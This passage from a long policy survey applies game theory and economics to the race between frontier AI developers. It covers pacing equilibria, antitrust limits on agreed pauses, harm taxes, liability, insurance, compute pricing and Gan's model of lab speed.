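| Between the two cut-offs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

If the danger grows with distance, they use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

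The lower cut-off matches the comparison for tied firms. The upper one is higher because a firm that slows down alone gets no matching slowdown from its rival. A leader that drops to safety's pace gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth while its rival keeps gaining on it. When both slow down, each also loses less profit to the other's progress, a benefit worth (1 − g)β. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so stronger business stealing makes firms more likely to get stuck in a race neither wants.

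At a hazard of 0.10, a tied firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to slow down, because doing so would lower its profit without reducing the danger, which depends only on the firm in front.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind starts racing at once and continues until it has caught up, so its rival gains no lasting lead by speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh show that a blunter threat, to race forever after any departure from the safe pace, also sustains that pace throughout the middle region.

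Restraint also has to begin before developers are far past the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and the firms are tied more than 2.1 years of full-speed work above the threshold. They would have to pause for over four years before safety caught up, and they would be in danger throughout, so both would do better to keep racing.

### Why faster safety progress may not be enough

When safety advances faster, pacing firms give up less growth and both cut-offs fall. In the example, at a constant hazard of 0.10, racing is no longer an equilibrium once g exceeds two thirds.

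That depends on the danger jumping as soon as the leader crosses the threshold. Suppose instead that the danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold. Racing firms pull away from safety at a speed of 1 − g, so as g approaches 1, the extra profit and the extra danger from racing shrink together.

When g is 0.5, racing is an equilibrium in the example if each unit of distance adds no more than 0.077 to the yearly hazard. As g approaches 1, this limit falls to 0.006 but no further. Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint much easier, but racing is still an equilibrium if the danger builds slowly enough.

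### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers finish models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between completion and release, and assume that rivals learn of a model only on release. A firm can then race in secret for L years and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds.

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the lag can be at most 7.7 years when the hazard is 0.10 and 1.4 years when it is 0.06. Above the upper cut-off, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium in this version of the model, however short the lag, so disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

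Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag or remove it.

This version also assumes that a model is harmless until it is released. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret takes the risk before it earns anything from the model, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival would be in danger without knowing it.

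### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The example is a prisoner's dilemma if the firms must choose once and keep to their choice. At a hazard of 0.10, a firm's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| Firm races | 50 | 8.3 |

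If the firms can see and respond to each other's moves immediately, neither can get the payoff of 50, because its rival would stop pacing. The game is then a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each firm holds back if it is confident that the other will. If the lag is longer than 7.7 years, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If the hazard is below 0.05, the game is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms prefer the race.

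*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a stag hunt by another route, without any responses over time. Two sides decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. The winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, which costs each side D. If neither builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone expects

(1 − q)W − qD,

which is positive only if q is below W / (W + D). Below that point the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. The crossover is 50 percent if D equals W, and lower if a catastrophe is worse than winning is good.

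The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash stressed how bad losing would be, but the loser's payoff does not appear in the formula, because a side whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. Fear of defeat is a reason to race against a rival that is racing, and the post concludes that the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance.

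The argument is weakest in the value it assigns to winning. One commenter noted that W could be larger than D, for instance for a leader who expects AI to save them from ageing and death. If W is twice D, the crossover rises to 67 percent. The post also assumes that only the winner's AI matters. Its author acknowledged in the comments that if a loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe, pausing might become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk.

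### What makes cooperation likelier

In a stag hunt, a developer's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. Askell and colleagues work with four payoffs and the probability p that the rival is careful. Suppose a developer gets 10 if both are careful, 2 if it alone is careful, 8 if it alone is careless and 4 if both are careless. It should be careful if

10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p),

that is, if p is above one half.

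Each of their five factors corresponds to one number here. Cooperation is more likely when p is higher, when the payoffs from mutual care (10) and from being careful beside a careless rival (2) are higher, and when the payoffs from betrayal (8) and mutual carelessness (4) are lower. If the payoff from being careful beside a careless rival were 3, a developer would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would be careful to choose care itself. If the payoff from betrayal were 12, a developer would do better by being careless even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

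Askell and her co-authors propose four strategies: correcting false beliefs about how far developers' interests conflict, joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards or penalties tied to safety standards. They suggest increasing openness in small steps, so that no developer can gain much by cheating at any one step. They also think industry self-regulation may need government backing. The American nuclear operators' inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a regulator can impose sanctions on nuclear operators.

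### Whether competitors may agree on a pace

Developers could build trust faster by talking to each other about pace, but in the United States that is legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds outright. Those include agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

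A safety defence could fail even if a court did weigh benefits and harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out and risk triple damages.

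The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A developer that pauses on its own raises little concern because it makes no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, fall in between. The commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause work would also help to prove that an agreement exists.

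The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no agreement, since each only watches the other and responds. In the middle region, though, two firms that are already racing need some assurance from each other before they slow down, and exchanging it is legally dangerous.

Publicly supporting a slowdown may be enough to draw an antitrust lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Dario Amodei's proposal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust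 waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Competitors have little official guidance on collaboration. According to the American Action Forum, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on the subject and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. In February 2026 the agencies said they planned to write new guidelines (Perlman, *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, 2026). Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason for not collaborating more on security.

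The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

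Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. Many of them thought existing law could separate real safety work from collusion, but wanted guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A promise to release models later, however, is much harder to defend than joint safety research. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set levels of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

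### More rivals and unequal fears

Restraint is harder with more than the model's two firms, because one firm above the threshold is enough to endanger everybody. In the example based on Askell and colleagues' payoffs, a developer needs a 50 percent chance that all its rivals will hold back before it will do the same. If each rival is 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, a developer with one rival is well above that level. With four rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41 percent.

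The model also leaves out new entrants. A newcomer could safely race up to the threshold, but pacing would end if the newcomer didn't stop there. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

The firms must also agree on how large the danger is. If one believes the hazard is 0.10 and the other believes it is 0.03, the second values racing at 20 and pacing at 14.3, so it races. If the two are tied, the first gains nothing by slowing down alone, so the less worried firm determines how fast both go. Askell and her co-authors expect the same problem, because a cautious company has less reason to trust a rival that plays down the risk. Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, which no developer knows today.

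The model assumes for simplicity that development costs nothing, so a firm saves no money by pausing, which weakens its incentive for restraint. Real developers would save a great deal, at least on computing power they have not yet bought.

Even successful cooperation can be unsafe. When r + λ is below α, as it is in the example at a hazard of 0.10, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing ahead while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they risk a catastrophe. This result may depend heavily on the exponential profit function, under which a leader's profit keeps growing as it pulls ahead.

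A more basic limit on self-restraint is that the firms count only their own profits. At a hazard of 0.03, both would choose to race even if they trusted each other completely and the law let them agree on anything. If a catastrophe also cost each firm a fixed sum for the harm to outsiders, pacing would become the better choice for both once that sum exceeded about 29 times a firm's starting yearly profit.

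## The view that the harm should be priced and the number of firms left alone

When firms ignore the harm they do to outsiders, the standard remedy in economics is to make them pay for it. If each developer had to pay the full cost of the danger it created, the government would not have to decide how many developers there should be or how fast they should work.

### A charge equal to the harm

Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in the early twentieth century. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had already described this kind of harm, but Medema (2020) notes that they hesitated to recommend state action because it could be worse than the harm itself.

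A government can collect the money before the harm, as a tax on the expected damage, or afterwards, by holding the firm liable for the actual damage. In the example from the first section, a shortcut in testing added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost other people 900. The tax would be 9, due immediately, while liability would be 900, due only if the catastrophe happened. Either way, the developer expects to pay 9 for a shortcut that was worth 4 to it, an expected loss of 5.

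Liability has the advantage that the government doesn't need to estimate the risk in advance. The developer, which usually knows its own product best, does so instead.

### Why the right charge depends on market structure

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan argued that a charge equal to the full harm is right only under competition. A firm with market power already sells less than is best for society, and the charge makes it sell even less. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* outlines the argument.

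Suppose again that a product costs 10 per unit to make and that the number of units sold is 20 minus the price. Suppose also that each unit does 4 of harm to outsiders. The best output for society is then 6 units, because the sixth is worth 14 to its buyer and costs 14 including the harm. A competitive industry sells 10 units, and a tax of 4 per unit cuts that to 6. A monopolist sells only 5 units without the tax. The tax cuts its sales to 3 and reduces the net benefit to society from 17.5 to 13.5.

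The table shows the charge per unit that would lead to the best output when each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

| Firms | Right charge if the harm is 4 | Right charge if the harm is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 (a subsidy) | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Very many | 4 | 8 |

Market structure matters much less in the last column, because market power is a small part of the problem when the harm is large compared with what the product is worth. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann similarly replied to Buchanan in 1984 that the gains from charging for pollution would probably far exceed the losses from market power. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, also found that the tax can help under monopoly if the monopolist's distortion is small.

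Buchanan's objection can still matter in practice. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied American cement, a concentrated industry with high carbon emissions. If a ton of carbon does $45 of harm, the best tax is only $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 on the coast. The coastal tax is lower because foreign producers, who don't pay it, would gain sales and emit carbon themselves. With a matching tax on imports, the best coastal rate rises to $25. A charge on American AI developers alone would have the same weakness if customers could switch to foreign models.

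### Harms too large to pay for

Liability works only if the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. Lawyers call them "judgment-proof" because they cannot pay in full the damages a court may award.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could cause an accident costing $10 trillion. A precaution that lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points saves society $10 billion on average. It saves the developer at most $0.5 billion, so the developer would not spend $1 billion on it. Doubling the possible harm would not change the developer's calculation.

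Liability works even less well for a catastrophe, which may destroy the developer along with everything else. In the shortcut example, suppose the 100 that the developer would lose is all it owns. It would have nothing left to pay the 900 in damages, so liability adds nothing to its expected loss and the shortcut is again worth 4. After the worst outcomes, there might be no court to order payment and nobody to receive it. A tax due before release avoids this problem but requires someone to estimate the risk in advance.

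### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $200 million a year. Whether the developer buys the safeguard depends on the liability and insurance rules.

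| Rule | What the safeguard saves the developer each year |
|---|---|
| Liability only | $20 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can see the safeguard | $200 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot see it | Nothing |
| Developers must own at least $20 billion | $200 million, but this developer could not operate |

If the insurer can check whether the developer has bought the safeguard, it lowers the premium from $400 million to $200 million for a developer that has, so the developer buys it. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2004) concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory insurance may be worse than a minimum asset requirement. But asset requirements may shut out firms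 whose activities are worthwhile. In frontier AI, they would reduce the number of developers, which this view aims to leave alone.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since market pressure does little to prevent those. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. Ideally, they would use a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want the other developers inspected. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

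Critics of regulation by insurance point to cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. An insurer's assets are also limited, so it has no reason to charge for losses beyond what it could pay, and its premiums would leave out the worst catastrophes.

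### Taxes while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove disastrous. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so waiting provides information about the risk.

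Adoption should start in the sectors where misuse would do the least harm and speed up as confidence grows. In the paper's numerical example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to go back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The benefits also grow so large over time that a short delay reduces them relatively little.

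Firms adopt too early because they count only their own damage. The tax that corrects this in each sector, per year of use, is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g).

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly hazard rate if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Q is the quality of the new technology, which grows at rate g, and ρ is the discount rate. A disaster does yearly damage of δQ to society, of which the firm bears γQ.

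In the slower-growth case, μ is 0.2, λ is 0.05, η is 0.5, ρ is 0.04 and g is 0.026. If δ is 3 and γ is 1, the tax starts at 71 percent of the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 0.08 and the tax to 30 percent.

A single tax rate for every sector works only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also suffer the most themselves. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so such a company would be among the first to adopt the new technology whatever the uniform rate. Acemoglu and Lensman show that in such cases, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can be better than no regulation.

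The case for waiting depends on their assumption that society learns about the dangers at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. If people can discover the dangers only by using it, they learn less during a delay. They also model each sector as one representative firm and leave market structure to later research, so the taxes in their model correct for harm that firms don't pay for, but not for a race between firms.

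### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

The effect of a charge for actual harm on a developer's decision depends on how much harm the developer expects. Suppose a release would earn a developer 10, and society thinks it has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 200. The developer puts the chance at 2 percent. Under full liability it expects to pay 4 and gain 6, so it releases the product, although society expects a net loss of 10.

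Guerreiro and colleagues study disagreement about risk between a developer and society in a model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its product to everyone at once, or first test it on a limited number of users and then decide. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a charge equal to the actual harm leads to the right decisions. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it releases the product too widely even with the charge.

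A tax based on the regulator's own estimate would stop the release in the example, but getting the developer to run a test of the right size is harder. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable launch, so it sees more value in a test and less danger. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of test users. A developer that sees twice as high a ratio of benefit to cost as society does will then run a test four times as large as society would choose. To correct this, the tax would have to vary with the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. If developers had to report their optimism, they would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

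Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the number of test users. After seeing the results, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants to test on at least as many users as the limit allows and tests on exactly that many.

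In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, approval also still works when a developer cannot pay more than its sales revenue, whereas charges for actual harm then fail even if everyone agrees about the risk. Their recommendation has changed since the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found approval insufficient and favoured mandatory testing combined with liability.

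The model measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developers are right instead, requiring approval holds back useful products. Approval also works best when a release can be undone. If it can't be, the regulator can only allow or forbid the product at the start, and even a small test may be too dangerous for a system that might cause a catastrophe during testing.

Charges can also discourage developers from looking for problems. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend resources investigating possible harm, but doing so makes its innovation less likely to succeed. A regulator can fine the firm only if someone has proved the harm. If the regulator would otherwise let the product stay on the market, the firm gains nothing by finding proof of harm.

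More competitors can make it more likely that someone discovers a harm, even though each has fewer resources for investigation. If a lone firm has a 40 percent chance of discovering a harm and each of three rivals has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one of the three discovers it is 49 percent. Figueroa and colleagues find that competition can raise the total effort put into investigation when luck plays a large part in deciding who leads the market.

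### Changing the price of compute

A government could instead change the price of what developers buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance, p, decides who is likely to win the race. A developer's safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster:

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ),

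where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute it spends on each. The constants α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe.

If identical developers all face a higher price for compute, safety improves only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its odds of safety fall by 16 percent, because the stronger system creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A higher compute price would then improve safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent, and a higher price would reduce safety. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so we can't tell from the model whether a general compute tax would make development safer.

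Subsidies for one developer are just as hard to judge. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the developer may spend much of it on performance. Even a subsidy for the more safety-conscious of two developers can raise the risk, since the other may neglect safety to keep up. In the model, a very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely by creating a dominant firm, which can concentrate on safety because its rival can no longer compete. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this result would not strictly hold if developers valued more advanced AI for its own sake, and not only as a way to win.

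### What a correct price leaves untouched

Even a charge exactly equal to the harm does not remove the reward for being first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose systems become better and safer the longer the firms work on them. In the baseline, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market and the second gets 30 percent.

Preemption makes firms release earlier, until leading is worth no more than following. The leader gets 70 percent of the value of a system released early, and the follower gets 30 percent of the value of one released at the most profitable time. The two payoffs are equal when the early system is worth about 43 percent as much as the later one. A tax equal to the harm makes unsafe systems less profitable, so the early system takes longer to reach 43 percent, but the firms still release at that point.

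Without a tax, both firms release at time 0.38, compared with a social optimum of 2.64. The tax delays release only to 0.78, which recovers 54 percent of the lost welfare. By Qi's formulas, a third firm would bring release forward to about 0.61, because followers would share the remaining 30 percent.

Qi recommends adding a minimum quality standard, which stops firms from releasing too early. In the model, the right standard would be enough on its own, and the tax would matter only if the standard allowed release before 0.78. But the right standard is difficult to set, and Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly been late in writing technical standards for its AI Act. A compulsory waiting period is a poor substitute if developers must stop improving a system once they submit it. In Qi's model, they then submit earlier to keep their place in the race, and the public gets a worse system.

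The Lee-Wilde race from earlier sections shows how the right charge depends on the number of developers. The winner collects 1, and each developer working at rate h creates a catastrophe hazard of 0.2h² a year. Suppose the invention is worth 3 to society and a catastrophe would cost outsiders 5. As it works, each developer pays a charge equal to the expected harm to outsiders, which is h² a year.

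| Developers | Rate with no charge | Rate with the charge | Best rate for society | Harm the charge should assume to reach the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 12 |

A charge based on the true harm of 5 is about right for two developers, too high for one and too low for five. With no charge, a lone developer ignores both the harm to outsiders and the benefit to its customers. Here the two cancel out, as in the alignment condition of Choi and colleagues. Charging the developer for the harm alone makes it too slow, which is Buchanan's point applied to a race. With five developers, each also tries to take the prize from the others, and a charge for harm does not cover this business stealing. Sharing the prize would reduce business stealing more directly.

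If the invention were worth only 1 to society, the same charge would be right for one developer and too low for two or more. To set the right charge, a regulator therefore still needs to know how many developers are racing.

But charging developers for the harm makes their number much less important for safety. Going from two developers to five raises the chance of a catastrophe before the invention from 11 to 15 percent without the charge, but only from 5 to 6 percent with it. This is a good argument for pricing the harm before arguing about mergers, provided developers pay while they work. If the government could collect only after a catastrophe, when they had nothing left, they would race as if there were no charge.

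## Whether the prize or the unpaid risk drives the speed

A charge for harm slows developers only to the extent that they hurry because they don't pay for the harm they cause. If they hurry mainly to win the prize, the charge leaves that motive in place, and a government might do better to shrink the prize. Gan has made the most direct attempt to separate the two motives.

### The value of a month

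Gan's three labs race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. To explain their speed, Gan asks what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay.

Gan calls the benefit of delay the value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that one more month removes. A value of 1 percent is a reduction of 0.01. At full speed the value is 8.3 percent, because an extra month of safety research removes about 11 percent but the labs also spend longer with dangerous models in use, which adds back about 2.6 percent.

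The month costs a racing lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the payoff arrives later. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which costs another 2.5 percent. The total cost is 2.75 percent. But a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard, since its two rivals create the rest. It therefore accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 percent. Gan calls this figure the lab's hurdle. In general,

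hurdle = N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, all three arrive together and no lab's odds change. The whole value of the month then counts, so a month clears the hurdle if it is worth more than 0.25 percent. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 points between the two hurdles, and the unpaid risk accounts for the other 0.5.

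### Removing one motive at a time

Judging by the resulting speeds and risks, charging for harm would achieve more than that split suggests. The last column gives the results for a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75.

| | Hurdle | Compute for capability research | Length of race | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
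| Each lab bears its rivals' losses too | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 8% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 10% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already bear the full hazard of their own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. In the lower-risk case the average is 44 percent, so the risk the labs don't bear matters more than the contest.

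The order matters because the effects of the two motives multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard requires three times as much added safety to give up any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, as it would if it counted all of the hazard. Making it count the rest cuts the safety it requires to a third. A charge for harm can therefore slow the race a great deal even when the prize is the main motive.

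Gan's unpaid risk covers only the other labs' losses. If outsiders would lose ten times as much as the three labs combined, a charge for all the harm would divide the hurdle by 33, to the common rule's 0.25 percent. This assumes that developers can pay, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

It also depends on a smooth contest. Charges work less well when a small lead decides who gets the prize, as in Qi's model.

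### More labs, open findings and restraint

Adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5 percent, research uses 11 percent of compute, and the risk is 53 percent. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 percent, research uses all the compute not used for safety, and the risk is 81 percent.

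These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs and is 7.5 percent with either two or five, although the total risk keeps rising up to five labs.

Openness has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so a lab that sped up its research would bring everyone's arrival closer and face the whole resulting hazard. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement.

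In practice, labs are less open than this, because they publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can read what they do publish. A lab that withheld its findings for four months could still multiply its odds against each rival by about 1.35. Complete openness might also weaken the incentive to invest, but the model leaves this effect out because it assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. Korinek and Vipra's warning about releasing dangerous models openly also applies here.

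If only one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a rule that binds all three. The other two labs cut research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep that pace would not hold in Gan's model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord not to slow the race. It sets no limit on speed, and making its safety audits mandatory would not change that. The audits could lower the risk by leading labs to do more safety research. But if every lab spent 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would still be 54 percent in a race, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on speed.

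If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would use part of the gain to go faster. A 25 percent increase in that productivity would lower the risk to 63 percent if labs kept their old speed, but only to 66 percent once they sped up.

The Accord might still affect speed if developers respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because auditors could reveal secret progress. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

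### How much of the result is assumed

The weakest part of Gan's calculation is the strength of the contest. Gan has no measurement of it, so he assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and then picks the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. Rearranging the hurdle formula shows what this involves:

κ(N − 1)π = value of a month − N·r.

The speed attributed to the contest is whatever discounting and unpaid risk don't explain. But labs might go that fast for other reasons, most obviously because their leaders think the danger is smaller than Gan assumes.

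The risk figures are also judgements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk under a strict safety regime. Gan applies the 40 percent to a one-year pause in capability research to work out how productive safety research is. The 25 percent case uses a forecasting team's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

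The contest accounts for less of the gap when the risk is lower. Its share, when it is removed first, falls from 69 percent at a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 35 percent at a risk of 15 percent. The fit fails below a risk of about 12 percent. At 10 percent, the value of a month is only 0.63 percent, which is below the 0.75 percent hurdle of a lab with no contest to win, so labs would put more than half of their compute into research even if speed had no effect on the prize.

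Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers range from 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. But a lab's behaviour depends on what its own leaders believe, and if they believe the risk is around 10 percent, we don't need a large prize to explain their haste.

The fit also fails in other cases:

- **The race would take less than about 13 months at full speed.** A short race packs the danger into fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure. With a nine-month race, the value of a month at the assumed speed is only about 4.6 percent. A lab whose rivals spend half of their compute on research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could.
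- **A one-year pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent.** Safety research is then too unproductive for delay to be worth much.
- **More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having models in use.** Delay then prolongs most of the danger.

The first case is a serious problem because Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the length of the race. If Gan keeps the baseline contest sensitivity instead of refitting it, labs in a 9- or 12-month race spend as much as they can on capability research. Removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the gap.

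Over the common rule's 69 months, the labs do almost no capability research, yet their compute keeps doubling every six months and ends up about 2,900 times larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reports in *Data Insights* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing at about that rate, fourfold a year. But investors would be unlikely to keep funding such growth if models barely improved. A rule that delayed arrival by at most a year would lower the risk to 47 percent, which is a more realistic measure of what coordination could achieve.

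### How long a lead lasts

The results of Gan's model depend heavily on κ, the strength of the contest. Halving κ cuts research from 50 to 8 percent of compute and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. The calibration can't determine κ, so we need evidence from the market.

Technical leads have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted just over three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

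Developers outside the leading group are further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months that year. By October the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, although Epoch AI found that the gap varied from four to 14 months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new method and the others work out how it was done. An average gap may therefore understate the lead a breakthrough would bring.

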